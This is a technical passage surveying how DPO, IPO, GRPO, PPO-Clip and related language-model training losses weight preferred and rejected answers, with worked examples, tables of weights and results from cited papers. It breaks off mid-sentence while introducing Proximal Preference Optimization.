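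The weight also doesn't depend on how strong the human preference was, even where annotators recorded it, as Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser point out in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026). Preference strength can still affect training when several people judge the same pair. If ten people judge it and one disagrees, the pair appears ten times, once in reverse, and the reversed copy limits how large the margin grows. But preference datasets often contain just one comparison per prompt, so the loss usually doesn't distinguish a narrow win from a decisive one.

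Rafailov and colleagues report degeneration without the sigmoid factor in a baseline called unlikelihood, which raises the log-probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. With equal coefficients on the two terms, its gradient for each pair has the same direction as DPO's, but the weight is constant. When the resulting model was asked to summarize Reddit posts, its text degenerated into repeating the word "when" dozens of times. The team therefore left the baseline out of its summarization and dialogue comparisons and used it only in a simpler test on film reviews.

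The published evidence for the collapse is two sample outputs, with no measurement of how often it happened. It also compares DPO's weight only with one that never decreases. Many other curves flatten out too, so the samples support using some form of saturation, but not the logistic curve in particular.

### What β changes

The constant $\beta$ enters the update weight twice, once as a multiplier and once inside the sigmoid. The multiplier mostly cancelled out in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments because they trained with RMSprop, which divides each gradient by a running average of its recent size. Inside the sigmoid, $\beta$ determines how quickly a pair's weight shrinks as its margin grows. The sigmoid factor falls to a tenth of its starting value at $z=2.94$, which is a margin of 29 nats at $\beta=0.1$ and about 6 nats at $\beta=0.5$, the value the team used for summarization.

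*ξ-DPO* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes $\beta$ as a filter that removes well-separated pairs from training. The paper works with SimPO, a relative of DPO that drops the reference model and uses the average log-probability per token as its reward, so typical gaps are fractions of a nat. At a gap of 0.5, the update weight is 0.38 with $\beta=5$ and only 0.07 with $\beta=10$. For misordered pairs, a larger $\beta$ instead increases the weight. A small increase in $\beta$ raises the weight of every pair with $z$ below about 1.28 and lowers the weight of every pair above it, so a trainer who uses one $\beta$ for all pairs cannot adjust the two groups separately.

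The best value depends on the data. Fan and colleagues reprint win rates from an earlier method, β-DPO, for pairs with a small and a large quality gap between the two answers:

| Data | $\beta=0.1$ | $\beta=0.3$ | $\beta=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small gap | 43% | 37% | 33% |
| Large gap | 7% | 28% | 31% |

Their explanation is that data with large gaps contain many pairs that need no further training and some that the model orders badly, and a large $\beta$ shifts weight toward the badly ordered pairs. This fits the formula, but the win rates don't establish it. $\beta$ also determines how far the policy moves from the reference model before its pairs lose their weight, so a small $\beta$ could do harm just by letting the policy move too far.

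### Preferences that no label contradicts

The slope $\sigma(-z)$ is positive at every margin, so training keeps raising the margin of a pair that always has the same label, and no finite margin minimizes the loss. For large $z$ the slope shrinks like $e^{-z}$, so if the gradient of the margin stays the same size, each further unit of $z$ takes about 2.7 times as much training as the one before.

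If the labels for a pair contradict each other, the best margin is finite. When a share $p$ of the labels favours one answer, the average DPO loss for the pair is lowest where $\sigma(\beta m)=p$, so the best margin is $\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. It is infinite only when the labels all agree, as at $p=1$.

In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Azar, Rowland and colleagues identified this as a weakness of DPO and proposed Identity Preference Optimization (IPO). The Bradley-Terry model can represent a preference of 100% only as an infinite reward gap, and the KL penalty in the RLHF objective then cannot keep the policy close to the reference policy, however large $\beta$ is. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) adds that RLHF has some protection that DPO lacks, because its separately fitted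 reward model typically gives a finite gap even to pairs on which every rater agreed.

IPO replaces the reward in the objective with the probability that a rater prefers the policy's answer to one from a fixed comparison policy $\mu$:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\mu}\big[p(y\succ y')\big]-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

A probability lies between 0 and 1, so it cannot overwhelm the penalty. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) draws the same contrast between the two methods: DPO's reward is unbounded and can dominate the KL term, whereas the preferences in IPO are bounded. On a fixed set of pairs, the objective leads to a squared loss around a target margin:

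$$L_{\text{IPO}}=\Big(m-\frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2$$

At $\tau=0.1$ the target is 5 nats. If a share $1-p$ of the labels points the other way, the average loss is lowest at $m=(2p-1)/(2\tau)$. With $\beta=\tau=0.1$, the best margins compare as follows:

| Share of labels for the preferred answer | Best margin under DPO (nats) | Best margin under IPO (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 22.0 | 4.0 |
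| 99% | 46.0 | 4.9 |
| 100% | no finite optimum | 5.0 |

When each pair has only one label, every pair considered by itself falls in the last row. In practice, DPO's margins still stay finite because training stops after a limited number of steps and similar pairs with opposite labels push the same parameters in opposite directions.

IPO's finite target also has drawbacks. Rho (2025), in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, criticizes IPO for setting the same target for a pair with an obvious winner and a pair that is nearly tied. The target may also be too low to correct the model's ranking. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) notes that the IPO optimum adds a constant to the reference model's log-odds, so it corrects a wrong ranking only if the constant outweighs the reference model's initial bias toward the rejected answer. In the earlier example with probabilities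 of 0.001 and 0.9, the log-odds start at −6.8, and a target of 5 nats raises them only to −1.8, so the model still favors the rejected answer. Finally, IPO fixes only the gap between the two answers. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that neither IPO nor DPO keeps each answer's own probability close to its reference value.

### Other curves over the same margin

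*Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) puts these losses in one family. Each applies a function $f$, taken from the literature on binary classification, to the same quantity, $z=\beta m$. DPO uses the logistic loss $\log(1+e^{-z})$, IPO the squared loss $(z-1)^2$, and SLiC the hinge loss $\max(0,1-z)$. The paper's version of IPO has its target at $m=1/\beta$, so it matches the original when $\beta=2\tau$. Its version of SLiC adds a reference model.

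The slopes at a margin of 0 are 0.5 for the logistic loss, 2 for the squared loss and 1 for the hinge loss. A constant factor matters little, so the table divides each loss's slope by its slope at 0. It uses $\beta=0.1$ and adds three functions from the family that no established method used: the exponential loss $e^{-z}$, the truncated squared loss $\max(0,1-z)^2$ and the Savage loss $1/(1+e^z)^2$.

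| Loss | −50 nats | −10 | 0 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | 1.99 | 1.46 | 1 | 0.54 | 0.013 |
| Squared (IPO) | 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −4 |
| Hinge (SLiC) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Truncated squared | 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Exponential | 148 | 2.72 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.007 |
| Savage | 0.05 | 1.15 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.0004 |

(The hinge has a corner at exactly 10 nats, where its slope jumps from 1 to 0.)

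The squared loss differs most from DPO on learned pairs. Once the margin exceeds the target of 10 nats, the weight becomes negative, so the update lowers the preferred answer relative to the rejected one until the margin is back at the target. Its value curve, $-(z-1)^2$, rises and then falls, which breaks the rule that a value curve must never decrease. The hinge loss gives a pair zero weight beyond its target, but in SLiC's original form the language-modelling term continues to act. *3D-Properties* (2024) derives the gradients when this term is applied to the preferred answer with a coefficient $\eta$, and the two answers no longer share a weight as they do in DPO. In log-probabilities, the preferred answer has a weight of $1+\eta$ and the rejected one a weight of 1 until the pair reaches its target, after which the weights are $\eta$ and 0.

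The losses differ more on misordered pairs. At −50 nats, the squared loss gives a pair six times its starting weight, and the exponential loss 148 times, so a few wrong labels could dominate a batch. DPO gives it just under twice its starting weight. The Savage loss gives such pairs almost no weight, which explains its reputation for robustness to outliers. This also means that it is not convex, although Tang and colleagues describe their family of losses as convex.

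The losses lead to different final probabilities in a small example from Tang and colleagues, where the reference model gives each of three answers a probability of one third. In the data, the first answer is always preferred to the other two, and the second to the third. Under DPO, the first answer's probability keeps rising towards 1 for any $\beta$. With $\beta=1$, the squared loss cannot meet its targets for all three log-probability gaps at once, because the gap between the first and third answers is the sum of the other two. It settles on gaps of two thirds of a nat between neighbouring answers, which gives probabilities of 0.56, 0.29 and 0.15. With the same $\beta$, the hinge loss has no further effect once neighbouring answers are 1 nat apart, at probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

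Early in training, when margins are small, the losses are more alike. A second-order approximation then turns each smooth loss into a squared loss, with an effective strength of $\beta$ times the ratio of $f$'s curvature to its slope at 0. The ratio is 1 for IPO and 0.5 for DPO, so DPO near its starting point behaves like IPO with half the $\beta$. The approximation also shows that these losses hold the policy close to the reference model on the answers in the dataset. The gradient of the KL divergence has the same squared form but averages over answers that the policy itself produces, so controlling one does not guarantee control of the other. In a summarization task, Tang and colleagues found that the two moved together when $\beta$ was large and were more loosely related when it was small.

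Their main experiment tested whether the choice of curve affects quality. They trained summarization models with each of the six losses over a range of $\beta$ values, for 20,000 steps each, and scored the outputs with an 11-billion-parameter preference model that stood in for human judgement. For every loss, the win rate first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point, and the peaks were similar in height and came at similar KL divergences. The squared and truncated squared losses did best with $\beta$ near 1, and most of the others with $\beta$ near 10. In a second test, in which the language model PaLM 2 compared summaries, the losses were again roughly equal, and the choice of $\beta$ mattered more than the choice of curve.

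This is fairly strong evidence that the logistic shape doesn't matter much, at least for summarization. It also limits the objection about infinite margins. Tang and colleagues remark that real preferences are almost never deterministic and that DPO behaves reasonably well in practice. Their experiments cover one type of task with ordinary human labels, so they don't show what happens when a program or a very consistent judge supplies the labels and contradictions are rare.

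### Adding information about the pair

All the curves above depend only on the margin. Several newer methods also use information about the pair itself. One of the simplest is DPO with an offset (ODPO), which, as *AMaPO* (2025) describes it, uses the difference between two scores from a reward model as the margin for that pair.

Margin-adaptive DPO, the method that Rho proposes, multiplies each pair's DPO loss by a weight computed from a reward model. Let $h$ be the reward model's score for the preferred answer minus its score for the rejected one. For most pairs the weight is

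$$w=\frac{\sigma(c\,h)}{\sigma(h)}$$

where the multiplier $c$ is above 1 when the two scores are close and below 1 when they are far apart. Suppose $h=0.5$ and $c=2$. Under the Bradley-Terry model, 62% of labels should favour the better answer. Labels that do so get a weight of 1.17, labels that don't get 0.71, and the weighted data look as if 73% of raters had favoured it. The policy therefore aims for twice the original gap. For pairs where the reward model strongly disagrees with the label, Rho sets the weight to 1, because the formula could otherwise produce enormous weights.

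The weight $w$ only multiplies a pair's value curve, so a pair whose label nobody contradicts still has no finite optimum. When the reward model agrees with the label, $w$ always lies between 0.5 and 2, a small range compared with DPO's own slope, which varies by a factor of 148 between margins of −50 and +50 nats.

Rho tested the method on Reddit summaries with a 7-billion-parameter model and reports better results than DPO, IPO and β-DPO. It beat β-DPO, the strongest of the three, by about 5% in net win rate at standard sampling temperatures and by 11.3% at a high one. Most of the gain came from strengthening the updates on close pairs. β-DPO adapts $\beta$ to the average margin of each training batch, and Rho notes that its linear rule can make $\beta$ negative when a batch is badly misordered, which would reverse the update. Tang and colleagues found little difference between well-tuned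 losses on a similar task, so the improvement may come more from the reward model's extra information than from any defect in DPO's curve.

Fan and colleagues put a ratio margin on the horizontal axis instead. It divides the gap between the two answers' average log-probabilities per token by the absolute value of their sum. If the preferred answer averages −0.8 nats per token and the rejected one −1.2, the ratio is 0.4/2.0, or 0.2. The ratio always lies between −1 and 1, and multiplying both rewards by $\beta$ leaves it unchanged, so $\beta$ drops out. The loss is the squared distance from the ratio to a target ξ, with only a weak pull on pairs already past the target, so its curve closely resembles the truncated squared loss.

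A trainer picks ξ from the distribution of ratios before training, for instance at the 90th to 95th percentile for data with small quality gaps. SimPO's sensitivity to its target margin, γ, motivated this approach. When Fan and colleagues lowered γ from 6 to 1 on data with small gaps, the win rate of a 2.8-billion-parameter model rose from 3.2% to 49.5%. On data with large gaps, the same change lowered it only from 31.5% to 30.2%. They report that the ratio version outperforms existing methods on several benchmarks and works across a reasonable range of targets.

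Khorasani and colleagues address the missing strength of preference directly. They use datasets in which annotators recorded how much better the preferred answer was, and subtract a margin that grows with this strength. In one version of their method, the number that goes into the logistic function is

$$\frac{\beta m-\tau k}{q(x)}$$

where $k$ is the recorded strength, $\tau$ here is a scaling constant, and $q(x)$ is a learned number between 0.5 and 2 that flattens the curve for prompts on which the feedback appears noisier. Take $\tau=1$, $q=1$ and $\beta=0.1$. At a margin of 0, a slight preference ($k=1$) has a sigmoid factor of 0.73 and a strong one ($k=3$) has 0.95. At 50 nats the factors are 0.018 and 0.119. Strength thus makes little difference at the start of training and a large difference later, when the slight preference has faded and the strong one is still having an effect.

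Their best variant also divides each log-ratio by the length of the answer. Trained from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it won 68% and 65% of comparisons against DPO on two sets of prompts, judged by a reward model. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares answers with those of a fixed model, its length-adjusted win rate was 21.6%, against 16.4% for DPO and 15.3% for SimPO. These comparisons change three things at once, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from weighting by strength. Khorasani and colleagues caution that the learned scale may reflect errors in the auxiliary models used to fit it as well as real uncertainty among annotators.

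Rho's method assumes that close pairs are the most informative. In *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report evidence to the contrary, though on different tasks and with a different notion of closeness. They used DPO to train models of 7 to 72 billion parameters on code and mathematics, always pairing a verified correct answer, as the preferred one, with a wrong answer. The wrong answers came from the model being trained, its original version or a smaller model. Those from smaller models produced better results for every size of model trained. For a 14-billion-parameter model, accuracy on code problems rose from 59.7% to 63.3% as the share of rejected answers from a 1-billion-parameter model increased from 0% to 100%.

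At the start of training, every pair has a weight of $\beta/2$, so DPO's weight cannot account for this difference. It must come from the other factor in the gradient, the contrast between the two answers. In an example from Cai and colleagues, the correct solution to a task is `max(xs)`. The wrong answer `min(xs)` differs from it on the essential point, while the wrong answer `max(0, max(xs))` differs only in an unneeded lower bound. In the second case, much of the gradient cancels between the correct and wrong answers, and what remains has little to do with solving the task.

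## How do PPO-Clip and GRPO weight rewards and penalties?

Standard DPO ignores how much better the preferred answer was. PPO-Clip uses that information, because its update weight is proportional to the advantage. The weight also depends on the token's probability ratio $q$, which compares the policy with the snapshot that generated the training answers. Differentiating the clipped loss gives the factor $w$ that multiplies the gradient of the token's log-probability:

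$$w=\begin{cases}|A|\,q & \text{if } A>0 \text{ and } q<1+\varepsilon\\[2pt] |A|\,q & \text{if } A<0 \text{ and } q>1-\varepsilon\\[2pt] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The update raises the token's probability if the advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative. With $\varepsilon=0.2$ the weights are:

| Ratio $q$ | Log-ratio | Upward weight, $A=+1$ | Downward weight, $A=-1$ |
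|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.69 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.7 | −0.36 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.19 | 0.17 | 1.19 | 1.19 |
| 1.3 | 0.26 | 0 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 1.10 | 0 | 3 |

The zeros follow a rule from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), which developed the method on simulated robots and Atari games. PPO-Clip ignores a change in the ratio only when the change would improve the objective. A good token at 1.3 is already more than 20% likelier than before, so its gradient is zero. A good token at 0.7 has become less likely, so it keeps its gradient. If the loss were flat on both sides, that token would have no gradient of its own to raise its probability again.

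The ratio appears as a multiplier because the answers come from the snapshot, while the update is for the current policy. Suppose training has raised a token's probability from 0.1 to 0.2 since sampling. The batch then contains the token half as often as the current policy would produce it, so each occurrence counts double. (The correction is approximate, because PPO adjusts each token for its own ratio but not for changes in the probability of the text before it.)

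Because of this multiplier, PPO-Clip gives a good token less weight as it becomes less likely. A token that is half as likely as before has half its starting weight, and one that is a hundred times less likely has a hundredth. DPO instead gives a badly misordered pair almost twice its starting weight. In PPO-Clip, a bad token gains weight as it becomes more likely, and the loss sets no upper limit on that weight, though very large ratios should be uncommon while the snapshot is recent.

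The clip has no effect on the first update after sampling, because the policy and the snapshot are still the same model and every ratio is 1. How much the clip matters therefore depends on how many updates a trainer makes per round of sampling. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, made one, so the clip never acted. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, makes 16, each on a different sixteenth of the answers. By the last update, the previous 15 have already changed the shared parameters, so a token's ratio can pass the clipping point before its own answer has been used. The clip removes only that token's own gradient, so updates on other tokens can still move its ratio further.

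Schulman and colleagues tested the clip on seven simulated robotics tasks, with three random seeds each. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1.

| Objective | Average score |
|---|---|
| No clip or penalty | −0.39 |
| Clip, $\varepsilon=0.1$ | 0.76 |
| Clip, $\varepsilon=0.2$ | 0.82 |
| Clip, $\varepsilon=0.3$ | 0.70 |
| Best KL penalty with an adaptive coefficient | 0.74 |
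| Best KL penalty with a fixed coefficient | 0.72 |

Clipping the log-ratio instead of the ratio worked no better. The test used policy networks with two hidden layers of 64 units, and language-model trainers adopted the clipping value of 0.2 from this very different setting.

### How GRPO turns rewards into advantages

A weight proportional to the advantage is not necessarily proportional to the reward, because the trainer chooses how to compute the advantage. PPO usually trains a value function for this purpose, a second network, often about as large as the policy, that predicts the expected reward. *DeepSeekMath* introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which does without this network. The trainer samples a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt, scores them, and compares each score with the rest of the group:

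$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Every token of answer $i$ gets this advantage, and the loss then clips each token's ratio as in PPO. Replacing the network with a group average makes little difference if the groups are large. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that GRPO is asymptotically equivalent to an ideal algorithm that knows the true expected reward at every step.

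Dividing by the standard deviation has a larger effect on the weighting. The judge's scores of 7 and 1 for one prompt, and 5 and 4 for another, gave advantages of ±3 and ±0.5 under a plain average baseline. The standard deviations are also 3 and 0.5, so GRPO assigns +1 and −1 in both cases, and a decisive win gets the same weight as a narrow one. In larger groups, GRPO tracks the relative distances between a prompt's scores but discards their overall scale.

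If a program marks each answer right (1) or wrong (0), and a share $p$ of the answers is right, the mean is $p$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The advantages are then

$$A_{\text{right}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}},\qquad A_{\text{wrong}}=-\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

| Success rate $p$ | Right answer | Wrong answer | Right, without the division | Wrong, without the division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
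| 0.1 | +3.00 | −0.33 | +0.9 | −0.1 |
| 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.9 | +0.33 | −3.00 | +0.1 | −0.9 |

GRPO thus gives more weight to each answer with the rarer outcome, whether a success on a hard prompt or a mistake on an easy one. The total weights on successes and failures are still equal. With one right answer in ten, the success contributes +3 and the nine failures together contribute −3. Labels of +1 and −1, which DAPO uses, produce the same advantages as 1 and 0, because the normalization cancels any shift or rescaling of the rewards.

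An answer gets the largest advantage when it is the only correct one in its group. For a group of $G$ answers, that advantage is $\sqrt{G-1}$, which is 3.9 for 16 answers and 7.9 for the 64 that DeepSeekMath sampled. A group with no correct answers has no effect, because every reward equals the average. With 16 answers per prompt, this happens 19% of the time when the true success rate is 10%, and 85% of the time when it is 1%. Groups with only correct answers have no effect either, and they become more common as training succeeds.

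DAPO therefore discards groups whose answers are all correct or all wrong and samples more prompts until the batch is full. This scales the average update by a constant without changing its direction, since the discarded groups contributed nothing. The filter helps because each batch contains more useful answers, which reduces noise. In the *DAPO* experiments, which trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems, it raised the AIME 2024 score from 42% to 50%, the largest gain from any single change.

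GRPO's weights also depend on answer length. The loss averages over the tokens of each answer before averaging over answers, so a token in a 1,000-token answer gets a tenth of the weight of a token in a 100-token answer with the same advantage. According to *DAPO*, this penalizes gibberish and repetition in long answers too little. DAPO instead divides by the total number of tokens in the group. This added only one point on AIME, but the paper reports that it made training more stable.

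Finally, GRPO adds a KL penalty directly to the loss, and this penalty changes each token's weight. With one update per round, the signed weight is

$$A+\beta\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-1\right)$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model that the KL penalty uses, not the recent snapshot. DeepSeekMath's training used $\beta=0.04$. A token that has become ten times less likely than under this reference model gets an extra upward push of 0.36, while one that has become ten times more likely gets a downward push of only 0.036. The downward push never exceeds 0.04, so the penalty resists the loss of a token much more strongly than a gain. DAPO drops the penalty, because training for long chains of reasoning is meant to take the model far from its starting point.

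### An objective over success probability

Normalizing by the standard deviation also changes the relative weight of easy and hard prompts in training. In *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, Davis and Recht (2025) show that several methods with right/wrong rewards maximize the average over prompts of some increasing function $h(p)$, where $p$ is the policy's probability of answering a prompt correctly. Each method's weights determine its $h$. The curve of $h$ has $p$ on its horizontal axis instead of an implied reward.

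The derivation for GRPO starts from the gradient of $p$. With $R=1$ for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one,

$$\nabla p=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[(R-p)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

The second equality holds because $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ averages to zero over the policy's own answers, so subtracting a constant from every reward changes nothing on average. GRPO divides $R-p$ by the standard deviation. In the idealized case where the group's mean and standard deviation equal their true values, the average update is therefore

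$$\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}=\nabla\big(2\arcsin\sqrt{p}\big)$$

and the implied objective is $h(p)=2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$.

Other methods lead to other functions. REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, gives right answers a weight of 1 and wrong answers 0 in its simplest form, so it maximizes $p$ itself. A form of rejection sampling trains on the average gradient of the right answers and ignores the rest. That average is $\nabla p/p$, the gradient of $\log p$. Dividing by the variance instead of the standard deviation gives approximately the log-odds. The slope $h'(p)$ is the value of a small improvement on a prompt:

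| Method | $h(p)$ | Slope at 1% | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | $p$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO | $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ | 10.1 | 3.3 | 2 | 3.3 |
| Rejection sampling | $\log p$ | 100 | 10 | 2 | 1.1 |
| Division by the variance | $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ | 101 | 11.1 | 4 | 11.1 |

Rejection sampling concentrates on hard prompts. GRPO gives more weight to hard and easy prompts than to those of medium difficulty, though the effect is much weaker than that of dividing by the variance.

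These slopes assume very large groups. For a group of $G$ answers, Davis and Recht derive

$$h_G'(p)=\sum_{s=0}^{G-1}\phi_s\binom{G-1}{s}p^s(1-p)^{G-1-s}$$

where $\phi_s$ is the difference between the weight that an answer gets if it is right and the weight it gets if it is wrong, given that $s$ of the other answers are right. For GRPO with two answers per prompt, $\phi_0$ and $\phi_1$ are both 1, so the slope is 1 everywhere and the implied objective is the same as REINFORCE's. With 16 answers, the slopes at success rates of 1%, 10% and 50% are 3.7, 2.8 and 1.9. The extra emphasis on very hard prompts is thus much weaker than the arcsine suggests, because most of their groups contain no success. The small constant that implementations add to the standard deviation, to avoid dividing by zero, also brings the objective closer to plain $p$.

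The second equality in the derivation shows that REINFORCE has the same average update with weights of 1 and 0, which never penalize a wrong answer, as with weights of $1-p$ and $-p$, which always do. Penalties of this kind therefore affect the noise in the updates but not the objective, as long as the answers come from the current policy. This makes one result in *DeepSeekMath* harder to interpret. In tests with a 1.3-billion-parameter model, GRPO outperformed a method that gave every right answer a weight of 1 and every wrong answer 0, and the paper credits GRPO's graded rewards and penalties. But GRPO also used scores from a reward model where the other method used a correctness check, so the better result may come from the scores, from less noise or from the normalization.

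Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any other $h$ to plain $p$. With a single prompt, every increasing function has the same maximum, and a sufficiently flexible model could reach 100% success on every prompt with any of them. The choice matters when prompts compete for the same parameters or when training stops early, but its effect is then hard to predict. They compare the choice to the one between logistic and hinge loss in classification, where the better option depends on the task.

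*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues instead for $\log p$, because supervised learning also maximizes the log-probability of the correct answer. Davis and Recht had objected that $\log p$ is a true likelihood only if a prompt has a single correct answer. The newer paper meets this condition by treating the final answer as the output and the reasoning before it as a hidden variable, so different lines of reasoning that reach the same answer count as one output. This gives $\log p$ a statistical interpretation, but only experiments can show whether it trains better models.

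All of this describes the average update when the policy has just produced the answers, and it ignores GRPO's division by length. Later updates in a round also depend on the clip.

### Moving and softening the clip

DAPO raises the upper clipping point from 1.2 to 1.28 because a limit on the ratio restricts rare tokens much more than common ones. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, a good token at probability 0.01 loses its gradient once it reaches 0.012, whereas a token at 0.9 would have to exceed 1.08, so the clip never affects it. *DAPO* reports that the tokens clipped from above had an average probability below 0.2. It keeps the lower point at 0.8 because lowering it would let training push the probabilities of penalized tokens to near zero.

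The change gives full weight to good tokens with ratios between 1.2 and 1.28, which previously had none. In log-ratios, the upper end moves from +0.18 to +0.25, so the interval is about as symmetric as before. A rare token still has little room to rise within a round. If its probability starts at 0.01, its gradient now vanishes once the probability passes 0.0128. Adding the higher clip raised the AIME score from 36% to 38%, which is weak evidence about accuracy because it amounts to less than one extra problem on a 30-problem exam. The team's main aim was to preserve variety in the outputs.

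Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), which *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025) introduced, clips whole answers instead of tokens. The reward belongs to the whole answer, so the method also measures drift on the whole answer, using the geometric mean of its token ratios:

$$s=\Big(\prod_{t=1}^{T}q_t\Big)^{1/T}$$

GSPO gives every token of an answer the same factor, $s$, or no weight at all. Suppose a four-token answer has ratios of 1, 1, 1 and 3, and $\varepsilon=0.2$. If the answer is good, GRPO clips the last token and trains on the other three, whereas GSPO drops all four because $s=1.32$ exceeds the upper limit of 1.2. If the answer is bad, GRPO gives the last token three times the weight of the others, while GSPO gives each token a weight of 1.32. Averaging therefore reduces the extreme penalty on a single token. In a 100-token answer with one ratio of 3 and the rest at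 1, $s$ is only 1.011, so a trainer needs a much narrower clipping interval for long answers.

*Soft Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) points out that clipping whole answers lets a few tokens with unusual ratios suppress the gradients of many others that have hardly changed. *HISPO* (2026) adds that GSPO treats an entire chain of reasoning as one unit and cannot distinguish its segments.

*Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) tests whether the factor $s$ or the cut-off matters more in GSPO. A 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model was trained on mathematics, once with both parts and once with the cut-off alone, and the learning curves mostly overlapped. The paper calls this result preliminary and reports a similar finding for GRPO. If the result holds, the sloping part of PPO-Clip's value curve, which comes from the ratio, matters less than the place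 where the curve goes flat. That is plausible when ratios stay close to 1, because the factor then hardly varies. The experiment provides less evidence about penalized tokens with very large ratios, where the factor would dominate.

Other designs replace the sudden cut-off with a gradual one. Zhu and Rosendo (2020), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Smoothed Algorithm*, blamed PPO's instability partly on the sudden flattening of its curve. They replaced the flat part with a smooth function and reported better results on continuous control tasks. Soft Adaptive Policy Optimization (SAPO) brings a similar idea to language models. It replaces the clipped ratio with

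$$f(q)=\frac{4}{\tau}\,\sigma\big(\tau(q-1)\big)$$

where the temperature $\tau$ controls how quickly the weight fades. The slope of $f$ is 1 at $q=1$ and falls off on both sides, and the update weight is $|A|\,q\,f'(q)$. With $\tau=1$ for good tokens and 1.05 for bad ones, the weights compare with PPO-Clip's as follows, for advantages of +1 and −1:

| Token | PPO-Clip | SAPO |
|---|---|---|
| Good, $q=1.3$ | 0 | 1.27 |
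| Good, $q=3$ | 0 | 1.26 |
| Bad, $q=0.5$ | 0 | 0.47 |
| Bad, $q=3$ | 3 | 1.17 |

SAPO keeps training on tokens that PPO-Clip would drop, and it limits the weight of a penalized token that has become much more likely. At its temperatures of 1 for good tokens and 1.05 for bad ones, the weight fades slowly, and later work suggests that this may be too slow. *Smooth Gate Functions for Soft Advantage Policy Optimization* (2026) tested another smooth function, based on the error function, on mathematical reasoning. Temperatures of 10 and 12 gave higher rewards than either 1 and 1.05 or the still sharper 13 and 15. The best curve was smooth but closed off quickly, which fits the finding that the cut-off accounts for most of the effect. *Soft Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) softens the clip and applies it to whole answers.

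### Penalties on old answers

SAPO uses a higher temperature for bad tokens because their updates are less stable when the answers come from an older policy. *Soft Adaptive Policy Optimization* attributes this to penalties lowering the sampled token's score, which shifts probability to all the other tokens, most of which are irrelevant to the context. A reward instead concentrates probability on the sampled token.

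A second cause is that rewards are self-limiting, unlike penalties on fixed data. The gradient of an answer's log-probability scales with one minus its probability, so the push on Canberra fades as training rewards it. As training penalizes Sydney, the same factor rises from 0.5 at a probability of 0.5 to 0.99 at 0.01, so the push gets stronger as Sydney becomes less likely. This hardly matters with fresh samples, because an answer with a probability of 0.01 makes up only 1% of the batch. In a fixed dataset, however, Sydney appears as often as before, and without a ratio or a clip in the weight, its log-probability falls without limit.

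Rewarding successes and penalizing failures are therefore no longer equivalent when the model trains on old answers. Arnal and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, study this case using the reward minus an adjustable baseline $V$ as the weight, without a probability ratio. A lower $V$ puts more emphasis on successes and less on failures. They prove that training improves the policy when $V$ is below the expected reward of the data, and conclude that training on old answers should rely more on rewards than on penalties. Their experiments on a simple choice problem and on language models support this.

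*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux et al., 2025) keeps the penalties but shrinks them as bad answers become less likely. Good answers get a weight that does not depend on the ratio, while the weight of a bad answer is the ratio, capped at 1. A bad answer that has become ten times less likely has a tenth of its original weight, and one that has become three times more likely has a weight of 1 instead of PPO-Clip's 3. A good answer that has become a hundred times less likely keeps its full weight, instead of the hundredth it would have under PPO-Clip. Le Roux and colleagues report gains on two mathematics benchmarks and find that using bad answers in this way works better than discarding them.

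PPO-Clip and GRPO make training less sensitive to failures than to successes, which is the opposite of loss aversion. They do this because the gradient of a penalty is harder to control.

### Putting the clip into DPO

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Proximal Preference Optimization*, try to give DPO the stability of PPO, so that a trainer can reuse the same pairs for several updates. Their method, P²O, takes each answer's implied reward against the fixed reference model, $h=\beta r$, and multiplies it by the answer's ratio $\rho$ to a recent snapshot. The method then puts the smaller of two margins into DPO's logistic function:

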